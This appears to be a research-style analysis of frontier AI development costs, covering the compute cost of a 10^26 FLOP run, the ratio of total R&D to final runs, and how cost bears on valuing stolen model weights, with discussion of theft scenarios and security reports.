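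The statement uses the word "most", so it allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, replied in the LessWrong thread that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26. Nesov thought the models below that threshold probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026, the last of which is the strongest model the company uses internally. A thief would probably want the largest or unreleased models, which the statement may not cover.

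Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how easily outsiders can guess too high. Nesov had put the first Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by working out how large a model Anthropic could serve at its prices with a plausible profit margin. After the disclosure, Nesov changed two main assumptions. The number of active weights fell from 650 billion to 450 billion, and the training text from 120 tokens per active weight to 60. Using the same six operations per weight per token as for DeepSeek-V3:

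earlier guess: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

revised guess: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This calculation assumes that the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, so compute grows with the square of the size. Cutting the assumed size by less than a third therefore halves the estimated FLOP, and halving the assumed text per weight halves it again. Both the original and the reduced assumptions are plausible to an outsider, but at the same price per FLOP, the original ones give a cost four times as high.

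Estimating cost from a model's abilities is also unreliable. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a company might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Post-training can also improve a model a great deal without any change in pretraining results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Anyone who assumed that each improvement came from a bigger pretraining run would have overestimated the cost.

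### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Turning Anthropic's limit into dollars takes the formula that Denain and Wu used:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

An Nvidia H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the usual sixteen-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 80 million GPU-hours

A training run that uses 40,000 chips for 12 weeks costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek-V3's chips worked at almost the same speed, on a run one-thirtieth the size.

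Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Their utilisation figures are for the H800, which has slower connections than the H100, so 35% is not especially optimistic for H100s.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $280 million | $370 million | $560 million |

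The full range is therefore about $120 million to $560 million. Either end is unlikely, because utilisation and price would both have to be at an extreme. If utilisation and price are independent and have the spread that Denain and Wu gave them, the middle 80% of outcomes falls between roughly $150 million and $450 million.

Heavy use of reinforcement learning would push the cost up. The model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20%. If half of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half to pretraining at 35%, the run would take 180 million GPU-hours and cost $360 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This is more than twice what the run would cost if all the FLOP went to pretraining at 35% utilisation.

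Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so these amounts are upper limits on their cost under each set of assumptions. The larger models could well have cost more. Nesov considered the possibility that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $480 million at $160 million per 10^26 FLOP. The amortised cost might be half that, $240 million, well below the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues projected for the most expensive model by the start of 2027. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next, larger model to January 2027. Nesov guesses that it will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $2.4 billion at the same rate, although newer chips should make it cheaper.

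Nesov also suspects that Fable 5.2 was made by training Fable 5 further. If so, its cost should include the cost of training Fable 5, just as R1's should include V3's.

The $160 million is a standard price for the work, based on renting H100s at $2 an hour, as DeepSeek's $5.6 million was. Anthropic's actual bill could be quite different. It has contracts for both TPUs and GPUs worth about $800 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Its chips have different speeds, and it presumably negotiates better prices than a small customer would get.

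A $160 million run would still be less than 2% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

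## How much of the development bill falls outside the final run?

Frontier developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Total computing is roughly one and a half to four times that of the final run in records of single projects, and four to ten times in company budgets. Neither range includes staff or data costs. The company figures are higher mainly because they include research that several models share or that never led to a model.

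### What each kind of spending buys

A failed run yields, at best, knowledge of what went wrong. Most failures during a large run are mundane. For example, a chip breaks, and the engineers resume from the last saved version of the model. Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware faults in two months of training Meta's OPT-175B. A flaw in the software or the training recipe costs more, because the saved versions may contain it too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, found a bug while training its 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3, after 1 trillion of about 11 trillion tokens, and started again from the beginning.

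Ablations give a developer evidence about a choice before it pays to try that choice at full size. They work because a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a fairly regular curve as models grow, so a few small runs can indicate how a large one will turn out. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

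Developers sometimes train smaller models to prepare for a larger one and sometimes to use as products. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, each on 300 billion tokens (Brown et al., *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The seven smaller versions have about 25 billion weights in total, compared with 175 billion for the largest, so training them took about 14% as much computing as training the largest.

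Data can cost more than computing. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's five-year agreement with the publisher News Corp at more than $250 million. Such licences cover several years of models, and sometimes the use of articles in products, so only part of the price belongs to any one model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is more than nine times the standard price of a 10^26 FLOP run. However, a valuer would probably exclude most of it as an unusual cost, because another developer could buy the same books lawfully for far less.

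Developers also spend compute on generating synthetic training data. Denain and Wu list this spending among the research costs that come before the final run, while the European Commission's guidelines count it as training.

Developers evaluate a model to learn whether it is ready to release. Engineers test saved versions on thousands of questions and longer tasks, and look for dangerous abilities. The cost of evaluation is hard to find. Cottier and colleagues combine it with experiments and failed attempts in a single factor, and the company budgets below don't list it separately.

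Staff costs pay for the people who decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. AI models now do some of that work, which moves its cost from payroll to compute. Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level request while humans supervise. The evidence is weak, since Claude models both studied the tasks and rated how automated they were. But if the trend is even roughly this steep, a staff share of development costs measured on 2023 models will be too high for 2026.

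### Records of single projects

The most systematic estimate for individual models comes from Cottier and colleagues. They started with the computing in the final run and multiplied it by a factor for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They put the factor between 1.2 and 4, with 90% confidence, and gave it a log-normal distribution. In that distribution, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

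√(1.2 × 4) ≈ 2.2

The evidence for the factor came from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's AI infrastructure in general. BLOOM's energy records, for example, imply that the whole project used 2.7 times as much energy as the final run. Cottier and colleagues applied the same factor to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, although none of the evidence came from either model. Both were much larger commercial projects, and their true factor could easily be higher.

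Newer open projects give firmer numbers because their developers counted everything themselves. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists the chip time used to pretrain SmolLM3.

| Work on SmolLM3 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pretraining | 69,120 |
| Ablations for the later stage of training | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

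The project's total computing time was 1.6 times that of the main run. Less than a third of the extra time went to a restart and debugging, and the rest went to ablations. At $2 an hour, computing for the whole project cost just under $900,000.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found a similar ratio for a series of models that includes its open OLMo family. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison et al., 2025) estimated that development had about half the environmental impact of the final runs. If impact is roughly proportional to computing, development and the final runs together used about 1.5 times as much computing as the final runs alone.

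| Model | Total computing ÷ final run | What the ratio rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's open models | 1.5 | environmental impact |
| SmolLM3 | 1.6 | recorded GPU-hours |
| BLOOM | 2.7 | energy use |
| GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra | 1.2–4 | one estimated range for all four |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3–5 | Lambert's estimate from common practice |

The two newest records are near the bottom of the range, but there are good reasons not to apply them to frontier models. Both teams could start from published methods and their own earlier models. SmolLM3 belonged to Hugging Face's third generation of small models, and the table excludes work on the first two. Both organisations also publish what they learn, so they had little reason to spend months testing ideas others had already written up. A company trying to build the world's best model has fewer existing results to build on.

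### Adding the staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated pay for four models, GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, with a simple product:

staff cost = number of contributors × share of full-time work × yearly pay × years of development

The staff cost estimate takes the number of contributors from the list in each model's paper. For most models, it assumes that the typical contributor gave 20% of a full-time job to the project, with a 90% range of 5% to 80%. For Gemini Ultra, it assumes different workloads for different kinds of contributor. Annual pay, including equity, taxes and benefits, has a median of $330,000 and a range of $210,000 to $690,000.

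Uncertainty about how much time contributors spent on a project affects the estimated staff cost much more than uncertainty about their pay. Suppose a paper lists 300 contributors to a project that lasted a year. If each spent 20% of their working time on it, they amount to 60 full-time people and cost about $20 million. At 5% the cost falls to $5 million, and at 80% it rises to $79 million.

By this method, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share drops to between 19% and 33%. Equity is hard to value because nobody knew in 2020 what a share in OpenAI would be worth, and the right figure depends on whether it should measure what the company gave up or what the employees eventually received. The estimates leave out operations staff and data centre workers.

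These shares make it possible to turn the 2.2 into a multiple for the whole project. If staff account for 40% of the total, computing accounts for the other 60%:

total development cost = 2.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.7 times the cost of the final run

GPT-4's final run had an amortised cost of about $40 million, and its total development cost was an estimated $147 million, including $59 million for staff. If staff costs stay at $59 million and all computing costs between 1.2 and 4 times as much as the final run, the total ranges from $107 million to $219 million. These totals exclude the cost of data.

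The staff share also depends on how the chips are priced. At cloud prices, GPT-4's final run cost $78 million and the whole project about $230 million. Staff still cost $59 million, but that is only a quarter of this larger total. Anyone who quotes a staff share should say whether it is based on the cost of owned or rented chips.

### Company budgets

Denain and Wu started instead from a company's total spending on computing for research and development (R&D) and estimated how much of it went to the final runs of released models.

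| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, while OpenAI's figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The final-run costs are estimates for all three companies. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu counted the base model's computing only once.

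A company pays for a model's research months before the release, so the analysis compares each period's spending with the models released in a window one quarter later. For example, it compares MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with the models the company released in 2025. One quarter is a short delay for companies growing this fast. OpenAI's cloud bill rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the typical delay were a year instead of a quarter, the spending window would move back nine months and, at that growth rate, contain only about half as much spending. OpenAI's final-run share would then be about 18%.

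MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on the very uncertain estimate for its video model Hailuo 02. With only that estimate changed, the share is about 13% at the low end of the estimate's range and about 46% at the high end. Without any of the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2% (90% range: 6.4% to 23.5%). Denain and Wu point out that this figure is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's training from the final runs but leaves the research for Hailuo in the total.

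Z.ai's 12.3% is more likely to be too high. Its R&D figure covers fees paid to outside computing providers and omits the hardware Z.ai owns. A complete figure would be larger, so the final runs would be a smaller share of it.

Two technical choices add to the uncertainty. The simulation draws one utilisation rate and one rental price for all of a company's models, on the assumption that both depend mainly on the market at the time, so errors in them don't average out across models. The analysis also gives two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix range is about a third of the middle of the main-text range, so the choice between them changes the estimated cost of that stage about threefold.

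The errors are too large to conclude much from the order of the three companies. A more reliable finding is that final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute at each of them, by the central estimates, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times Z.ai's. Three data points are too few to determine whether MiniMax spent relatively less on experiments because it could follow other companies.

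Epoch AI has also broken down the companies' total expenses, which makes it possible to add staff.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
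| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Staff account for 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. Both shares are just below the range that Cottier and colleagues found for single models, even though the two companies' payrolls include salespeople and managers. At Anthropic the share can't have been above 41%, because the $2.9 billion also covers everything else the company paid for.

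The two sets of MiniMax figures aren't fully consistent. This table shows $142 million of R&D compute over nine months, about the same as Denain and Wu's figure for twelve. If the twelve-month figure is too low, MiniMax's final runs took less than 22.6%.

### Anthropic's research and its customers

Total spending is a poor measure of development cost because it includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic, for example, spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and 60% of it went to R&D. That split is based on a December 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic projected $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI treated the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers. The revenue projection was close to the $4.6 billion that *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives for the year.

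OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its compute money on R&D in 2024, if the $5 billion estimate is right. By 2025 the split between R&D and serving customers was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Serving a billion users takes a huge number of chips, so dividing the company's whole compute bill by the cost of a final run would give an enormous multiple, much of it unrelated to developing models.

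Anthropic's half-year bill, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter figure from You add up to about $19 billion in nine months, nearly three times the bill for all of 2025.

Part of the jump reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's amended filing, which attributes $5.0 billion of the third-quarter cost to short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Part also reflects demand, as revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A thief serving customers with a stolen Claude model would also face both costs.

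The $19 billion includes training as well as serving. Downing concluded from the first version of the filing that most of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D. If that held through September, R&D took more than $9.5 billion. At 2025's share of 60%, it took $11.4 billion. Final runs would have cost roughly $1 billion if they made up about a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024. That would pay for six runs of 10^26 FLOP at the standard price of $160 million each. Anthropic released several Claude models in 2026, most of them below that size, so $1 billion looks like a reasonable guess and is perhaps too high.

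The size of Anthropic's fleet also suggests that much of the development bill falls outside the final run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using chips equivalent to 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Those chips provide about 10.4 billion GPU-hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 80 million GPU-hours, or 0.8% of that total.

Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its research computing, though not yet in the way a valuer would need. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that each developer report how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The allocation figures concern safety and cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, when about 6% of R&D compute went to safety research. Anthropic considers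 this figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs.

News reports give incompatible explanations of a 12% figure in the same release. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research. Neither version gives the share that went to final runs. A single week would also be a bad sample for measuring that share, since it would be very high during a big run and could be close to zero just afterward.

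A figure for a whole year would be much more useful, and outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor these measurements. If the table also had a line for the final runs of released models, it would give the first multiple for a frontier company that did not depend on outsiders' guesses.

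### Why one method gives 2 and the other gives 10

The project records count the work that people did for a particular model. The company budgets cover a whole year and treat everything except the final runs as research, which includes a lot of spending that the project records leave out.

Training an unreleased model, such as one of Anthropic's three, counts as research in a company's budget until the model comes out, even if the run was as large and successful as any behind a model on sale. The project record for a released Claude model would not include that training unless engineers had used the unreleased model to make training data.

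Long-range research is another cost outside the final run. A laboratory may spend years on a new architecture or a new way of training agents before any product uses it, and much of this work leads nowhere. A company budget includes the cost of the failed experiments, but a project record usually doesn't, because the engineers who worked on the released model never ran them.

Other research serves many models. Better software for training on thousands of chips, cleaner data and good tests benefit every later release. DeepSeek's months of work on V2's architecture also helped V3 and R1. Project records tend to treat such work as already done when the project starts.

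Some of the gap also comes from measuring dollars instead of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs, since chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers look for bugs. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, a company that spends 10% of its budget on final runs performs about 18% of its operations in them. Its total is then 10 times the final runs in dollars but 5.5 times in FLOP. Dollars are the right measure for pricing a theft, because a rival that ran its own experiments would pay for idle chips too.

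The evidence also comes from different years. BLOOM, OPT-175B and GPT-3 date from 2020 to 2022, when developers spent most of their effort on pretraining and much less on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. These sources don't show how much of the rise from 2 to 10 is a real change over time.

### Dividing shared research among models

A hypothetical company with OpenAI's 2024 totals would spend $500 million on final runs and $4.5 billion on all other R&D compute. If it released five models that year, each with a $100 million final run and $120 million of experiments specific to it, those experiments would total $600 million. The remaining $3.9 billion would be research that several models share or that led to no model. The development cost of any one of the five would depend on how much of that $3.9 billion is counted toward it.

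| Research charged to the model | Amount | Total with final run | Multiple of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the experiments for that model | $120 million | $220 million | 2.2 |
| A fifth of all research | $900 million | $1 billion | 10 |
| All research | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 46 |

All three totals come from the same accounts. The first matches the median that Cottier and colleagues found, and the second is close to Denain and Wu's result for OpenAI, so both studies could be right about the same company.

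The third figure is too high for most purposes. Charging $4.5 billion to each of the five models totals $23 billion, more than four times what the company spent. The full charge makes sense only when valuing a single model for a rival who would otherwise have to repeat all of the research, including the dead ends, to get it. Few rivals would repeat the dead ends in another company's long-range research just to build one model.

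Equal shares look less fair when the models differ, as real ones do. Suppose one flagship cost $300 million to train and four smaller models cost $50 million each.

| Way of dividing the $4.5 billion | Flagship | Each smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $1.2 billion (4 times its run) | $950 million (19 times) |
| By cost of the final run | $3 billion (10 times) | $500 million (10 times) |
| By revenue, if the flagship earns 80% | $3.9 billion (13 times) | $275 million (5.5 times) |

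Expressing development cost as a multiple of the final run's cost is the most practical method for an outsider, who can at least estimate training compute. People use this method, usually without noticing, when they multiply the cost of a model's final run by ten. It works badly for a small model distilled from a company's flagship, because the final run is cheap but the model depends on most of the research that went into the flagship. Ten times the cost of the final run could be far too low an estimate for such a model.

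Time complicates the division further. Research from one year also helps the next year's models. Return to the five equal models and suppose that half of the $3.9 billion in shared research will benefit next year's releases. Each of this year's models then carries $390 million of it instead of $780 million. But this year's models also used research from the year before. If the company is growing 2.5-fold a year, last year's shared research cost $1.56 billion, and half of that adds $156 million to each model:

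$100 million + $120 million + $390 million + $156 million = $766 million

The multiple is now 7.7 instead of 10 because a growing company spends more on future models than it inherited from past ones. If the company stopped growing, the two amounts would be equal and the multiple would return to 10.

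## What does a thief get with the weights, and what stays behind?

A thief with the weights has the full result of the final training run, but benefits from the other development spending only where it changed the finished model. For instance, if an experiment led the owner to a better design, the thief gets that design but not the measurements that showed why it was better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it evidently did not count leaks like the two RAND described. Without a confirmed case to test this on, the best substitute is open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has roughly what a thief would have.

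### What is in the file

| Spending | What the thief gets | What stays with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The whole result | Logs and earlier saved versions |
| Failed runs | A model without those mistakes | Knowledge of what went wrong |
| Ablations | The winning choices, built in | The losing options and the size of each difference |
| Data | What the model learned from it | The text itself, the filters and the mix of sources |
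| Code | The shape of the architecture | The software for training and serving |
| Evaluation | A model that passed | The tests and their results |
| Staff | The effect of past decisions | Skill, and the reasons for each decision |
| Long-range research | Only what reached this model | Everything else |

The table applies to a finished model. Someone who steals a model partway through training gets only the completed part of the run and has to pay for the rest.

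A $7,000 DeepSeek training run diverged because it used coarse rounding, so DeepSeek chose finer rounding for DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who downloads the model benefits from that choice, but the weights don't show that the coarser method failed. If DeepSeek hadn't published that result, someone who downloaded the weights and then trained a new model could have made the same mistake, perhaps in a much larger run.

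Training data mostly stays behind because it is bulky. At about four bytes per token, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens come to nearly 60 terabytes, around 90 times the size of its weights at one byte each. But a thief may be able to find a partial substitute in public text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and searched a large public collection of text for the documents that best matched the change in the weights. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the matched documents was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data.

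*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the data came from each source instead of looking for the documents. The average error for each source's share was as low as 5 percentage points on BERT and 10 on GPT-2, two small models from 2018 and 2019. Both methods need the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and a thief who copies only the finished version of a closed model doesn't have the earlier ones. Both studies also dealt with fine-tuning data, which is a tiny part of what goes into a frontier model.

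Code stays behind too, but the weights file reveals some of the design. A weights file normally labels each block of numbers and records its dimensions, so anyone who opens V3's can count the layers and the 256 experts that share the work in most of them. A separate settings file specifies that each token uses eight of those experts. The schedule that let V3's chips calculate and communicate at the same time can't be recovered from the weights.

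### The argument for total development cost

The thief gets a working model without paying for the failed attempts that were part of the cost of finding it. Suppose ten designs look equally promising, each costs $10 million to test, and only one works. A developer who tests them in random order will spend about $55 million on average to find it. The successful test accounts for only $10 million of that, but the developer could not have known beforehand how to avoid spending the other $45 million.

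Gekker and colleagues call weights "the end-product of that entire investment" in computing, data and engineering. They add that a rival country could use stolen weights to erase potentially years of technological advantage. A price based on a few months of chip time seems too low for a gain of that size.

The thief's purpose also matters. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people who only need to use or adapt a model would gain little from full information about how its developer produced the weights. If the same is true of a criminal group or a company that wants a cheap chatbot, most of the right-hand column in the table is of no use to them, and the weights alone give them everything they would have wanted from the owner's research.

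### The next model

The argument against valuing stolen weights at total development cost is that the research also contributes to the next model, which the thief still can't build. A RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest comparison between stealing weights and stealing algorithmic insights. Algorithmic insights are the new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, in training or in use.

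Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a thief with the weights of a frontier model can immediately run it, adapt it and profit from it without doing any more research. They write that a thief with an insight has no model yet but can use the insight to help build one generation of models after another.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Someone who stole the method before its developers published it would not have had a working chatbot, but could have made every language model they trained afterward much more useful.

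An insight can therefore be worth more than any single model. One of the report's invented scenarios includes a training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. A recipe could easily be worth that much. At the standard price of $160 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, one that halves the computing needed would save $80 million per run, or $240 million over three runs.

The advantage is temporary, because others may find the same technique or a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the rest of the field would match a twofold saving through its own work in about eight months.

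Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* argues that companies with few chips can copy innovations from frontier developers or train on the output of a rival's model, but that both methods mainly help them catch up. Only better algorithms and data of their own give them a chance of overtaking. Stealing weights is most like training on a rival's output, except that the thief can generate as much output as it likes without the owner noticing.

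In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that an adversary could match trillions of dollars and decades of work by stealing one file. In the same essay, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe "doesn't do that much" for China's government, and that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. These claims are compatible because the warning is about future systems that could do research themselves.

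The argument from the next model holds for successors trained from scratch but is weaker for models built on the stolen one. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on computing to turn the base version of V3 into R1 through further training, and a thief with a good base model could try something similar.

Users of open-weight models do this all the time. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a finding that Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. It also says that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data. Sequoia invests in AI companies, but there is little doubt about the general pattern. None of these users needed the original developer's notes to make a new model, although most were adapting an old one rather than trying to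 surpass the frontier.

The argument also doesn't reduce the value to the cost of the final run. In the earlier example of a company with five equal models, spreading the shared research over several years lowered each model's development cost by only about a quarter. The rest still paid for work that went into the stolen model. The cost of the final run is the right figure only for a rival that already knows the recipe or would do the same research anyway.

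### Can a thief learn the techniques from the weights?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone with access to the weights can work out some of the innovations behind them, so they treat protecting the weights as a first step in protecting insights.

Dave Banerjee is more sceptical. He argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief learns the architecture "but not much else", and so gains little that would help with research. The post is an overview that he dictated in seven minutes and polished for an hour, but it describes two exceptions. One is a model that keeps learning while in use, and may therefore have absorbed recent research. The other is a model that the owner trained on its internal documents. In either case, the thief might get trade secrets out of the model by asking it questions.

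A reader replied to the post that current frontier models don't reveal how their developers trained them, and doubted that the information was in their training data. Even a thief with a version from before post-training, which would refuse less often, might not be able to extract it. The reader thought a thief might learn more from the architecture. A bare list of numbers would be hard to interpret, but developers often save models as structured program objects, which could make some of the techniques easy to see. The reader also thought a thief might be able to work out some of the training data. The experiments on fine-tuned models have since shown that this is possible to a limited extent.

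The reader and Banerjee agree on the architecture and differ mainly on its value, which can be large. DeepSeek-V2's method of reducing the memory a model needs took a team several months to develop, and the method's main components are visible in the weights file. If DeepSeek had kept the method secret, a competent engineer with the stolen weights could have copied the design in much less time, but would still have had to work out how to train a model with it.

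On internal documents, RAND's experts seem closer to Banerjee. They recommend controlling the use of algorithmic insights as training data, even at the second of five security levels. They also warn that internal AI tools with broad access to a company's code could pass restricted information to staff who shouldn't see it. But a thief who copies the weights gets only what the model learned, not the documents a tool looks up when asked.

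For most models today, Banerjee's view is probably a fair summary of what a thief can learn about training methods, though it understates what a thief can learn about the architecture. The exceptions will matter more if developers increasingly train their models on records of their own research.

### An unreleased model that speeds up research

Banerjee thought the weights of a released model might not sell for much. Another government might pay $100 million or more, but the price would be lower if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. The thief would also struggle to undercut the owner's prices. An unreleased model could be worth more if it speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagined a thief stealing a future OpenAI model that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast, and using it to speed up their own research by the same amount.

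*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a theft in a detailed fictional scenario. In the scenario, an American company uses a model called Agent-1 to make progress on algorithms 50% faster, doing a week and a half's worth of research in a week. Stealing the weights would speed up China's own research by nearly as much. China's leaders expect the company to tighten security after the first theft, so they have to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for something better. They wait, and later order their spies and hackers to steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of research.

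The value of such a speed-up depends on what the thief already has:

extra research = (speed with the stolen model − speed with current tools) × time until the thief would have an equally good model anyway

Suppose a rival's research costs $25 million a month when its staff work without AI, and the rival would need six months to get a comparable model by other means.

| Speed with the stolen model | Rival now uses no AI | Rival's current AI gives 1.4 times the speed |
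|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3 extra months, $75 million | 0.6 months, $15 million |
| 5 times | 24 extra months, $600 million | 21.6 months, $540 million |

A rival that already has good AI tools gains only $15 million from a model like Agent-1, less than many final runs cost. Banerjee's model gives it more than the $500 million cost of the programme in the opening example. Neither the cost of the final run nor total development cost measures this benefit, since both are based on what the owner spent, not what the model can do next.

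These sums assume that the thief gets the same speed-up as the owner and that every extra month of research is as useful as the last. *AI 2027* predicts diminishing returns, so $600 million is probably too high even if the model is as good as Banerjee imagined. There is also no public measurement of how much any developer's unreleased models speed up its work. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of research in August 2026, but that figure describes who did the tasks and can't be converted into a speed-up.

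An unreleased model can also help train other models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that Chinese developers could use one to produce training data and to distil its abilities into smaller, cheaper models. DeepSeek has already distilled R1's reasoning skills into smaller models. A developer can distil a released model through its public service, but would need the weights or some other access to the owner's systems to distil an unreleased one.

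Aschenbrenner considered the theft of a model that could automate AI research the most worrying scenario, because a country that had been far behind could immediately start automating its own research, and any American lead would vanish. The missing notes and staff would then matter much less, since the stolen model could do much of the work of replacing them.

### When code and documents go too

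The table above would look very different if the thief also took the owner's code, experiment records and training data. Such a combined theft is quite likely. Banerjee said that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the algorithmic secrets, and *AI 2027* assumes the same of Chinese intelligence.

Secrets are much easier to move than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, treats stealing secrets and stealing weights as separate problems. It compares one kilobyte of key insights, about as much text as a long paragraph, with two terabytes for a frontier model's weights. It gives the ratio as around a million, but the two sizes differ by a factor of two billion. About 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce such insights from memory.

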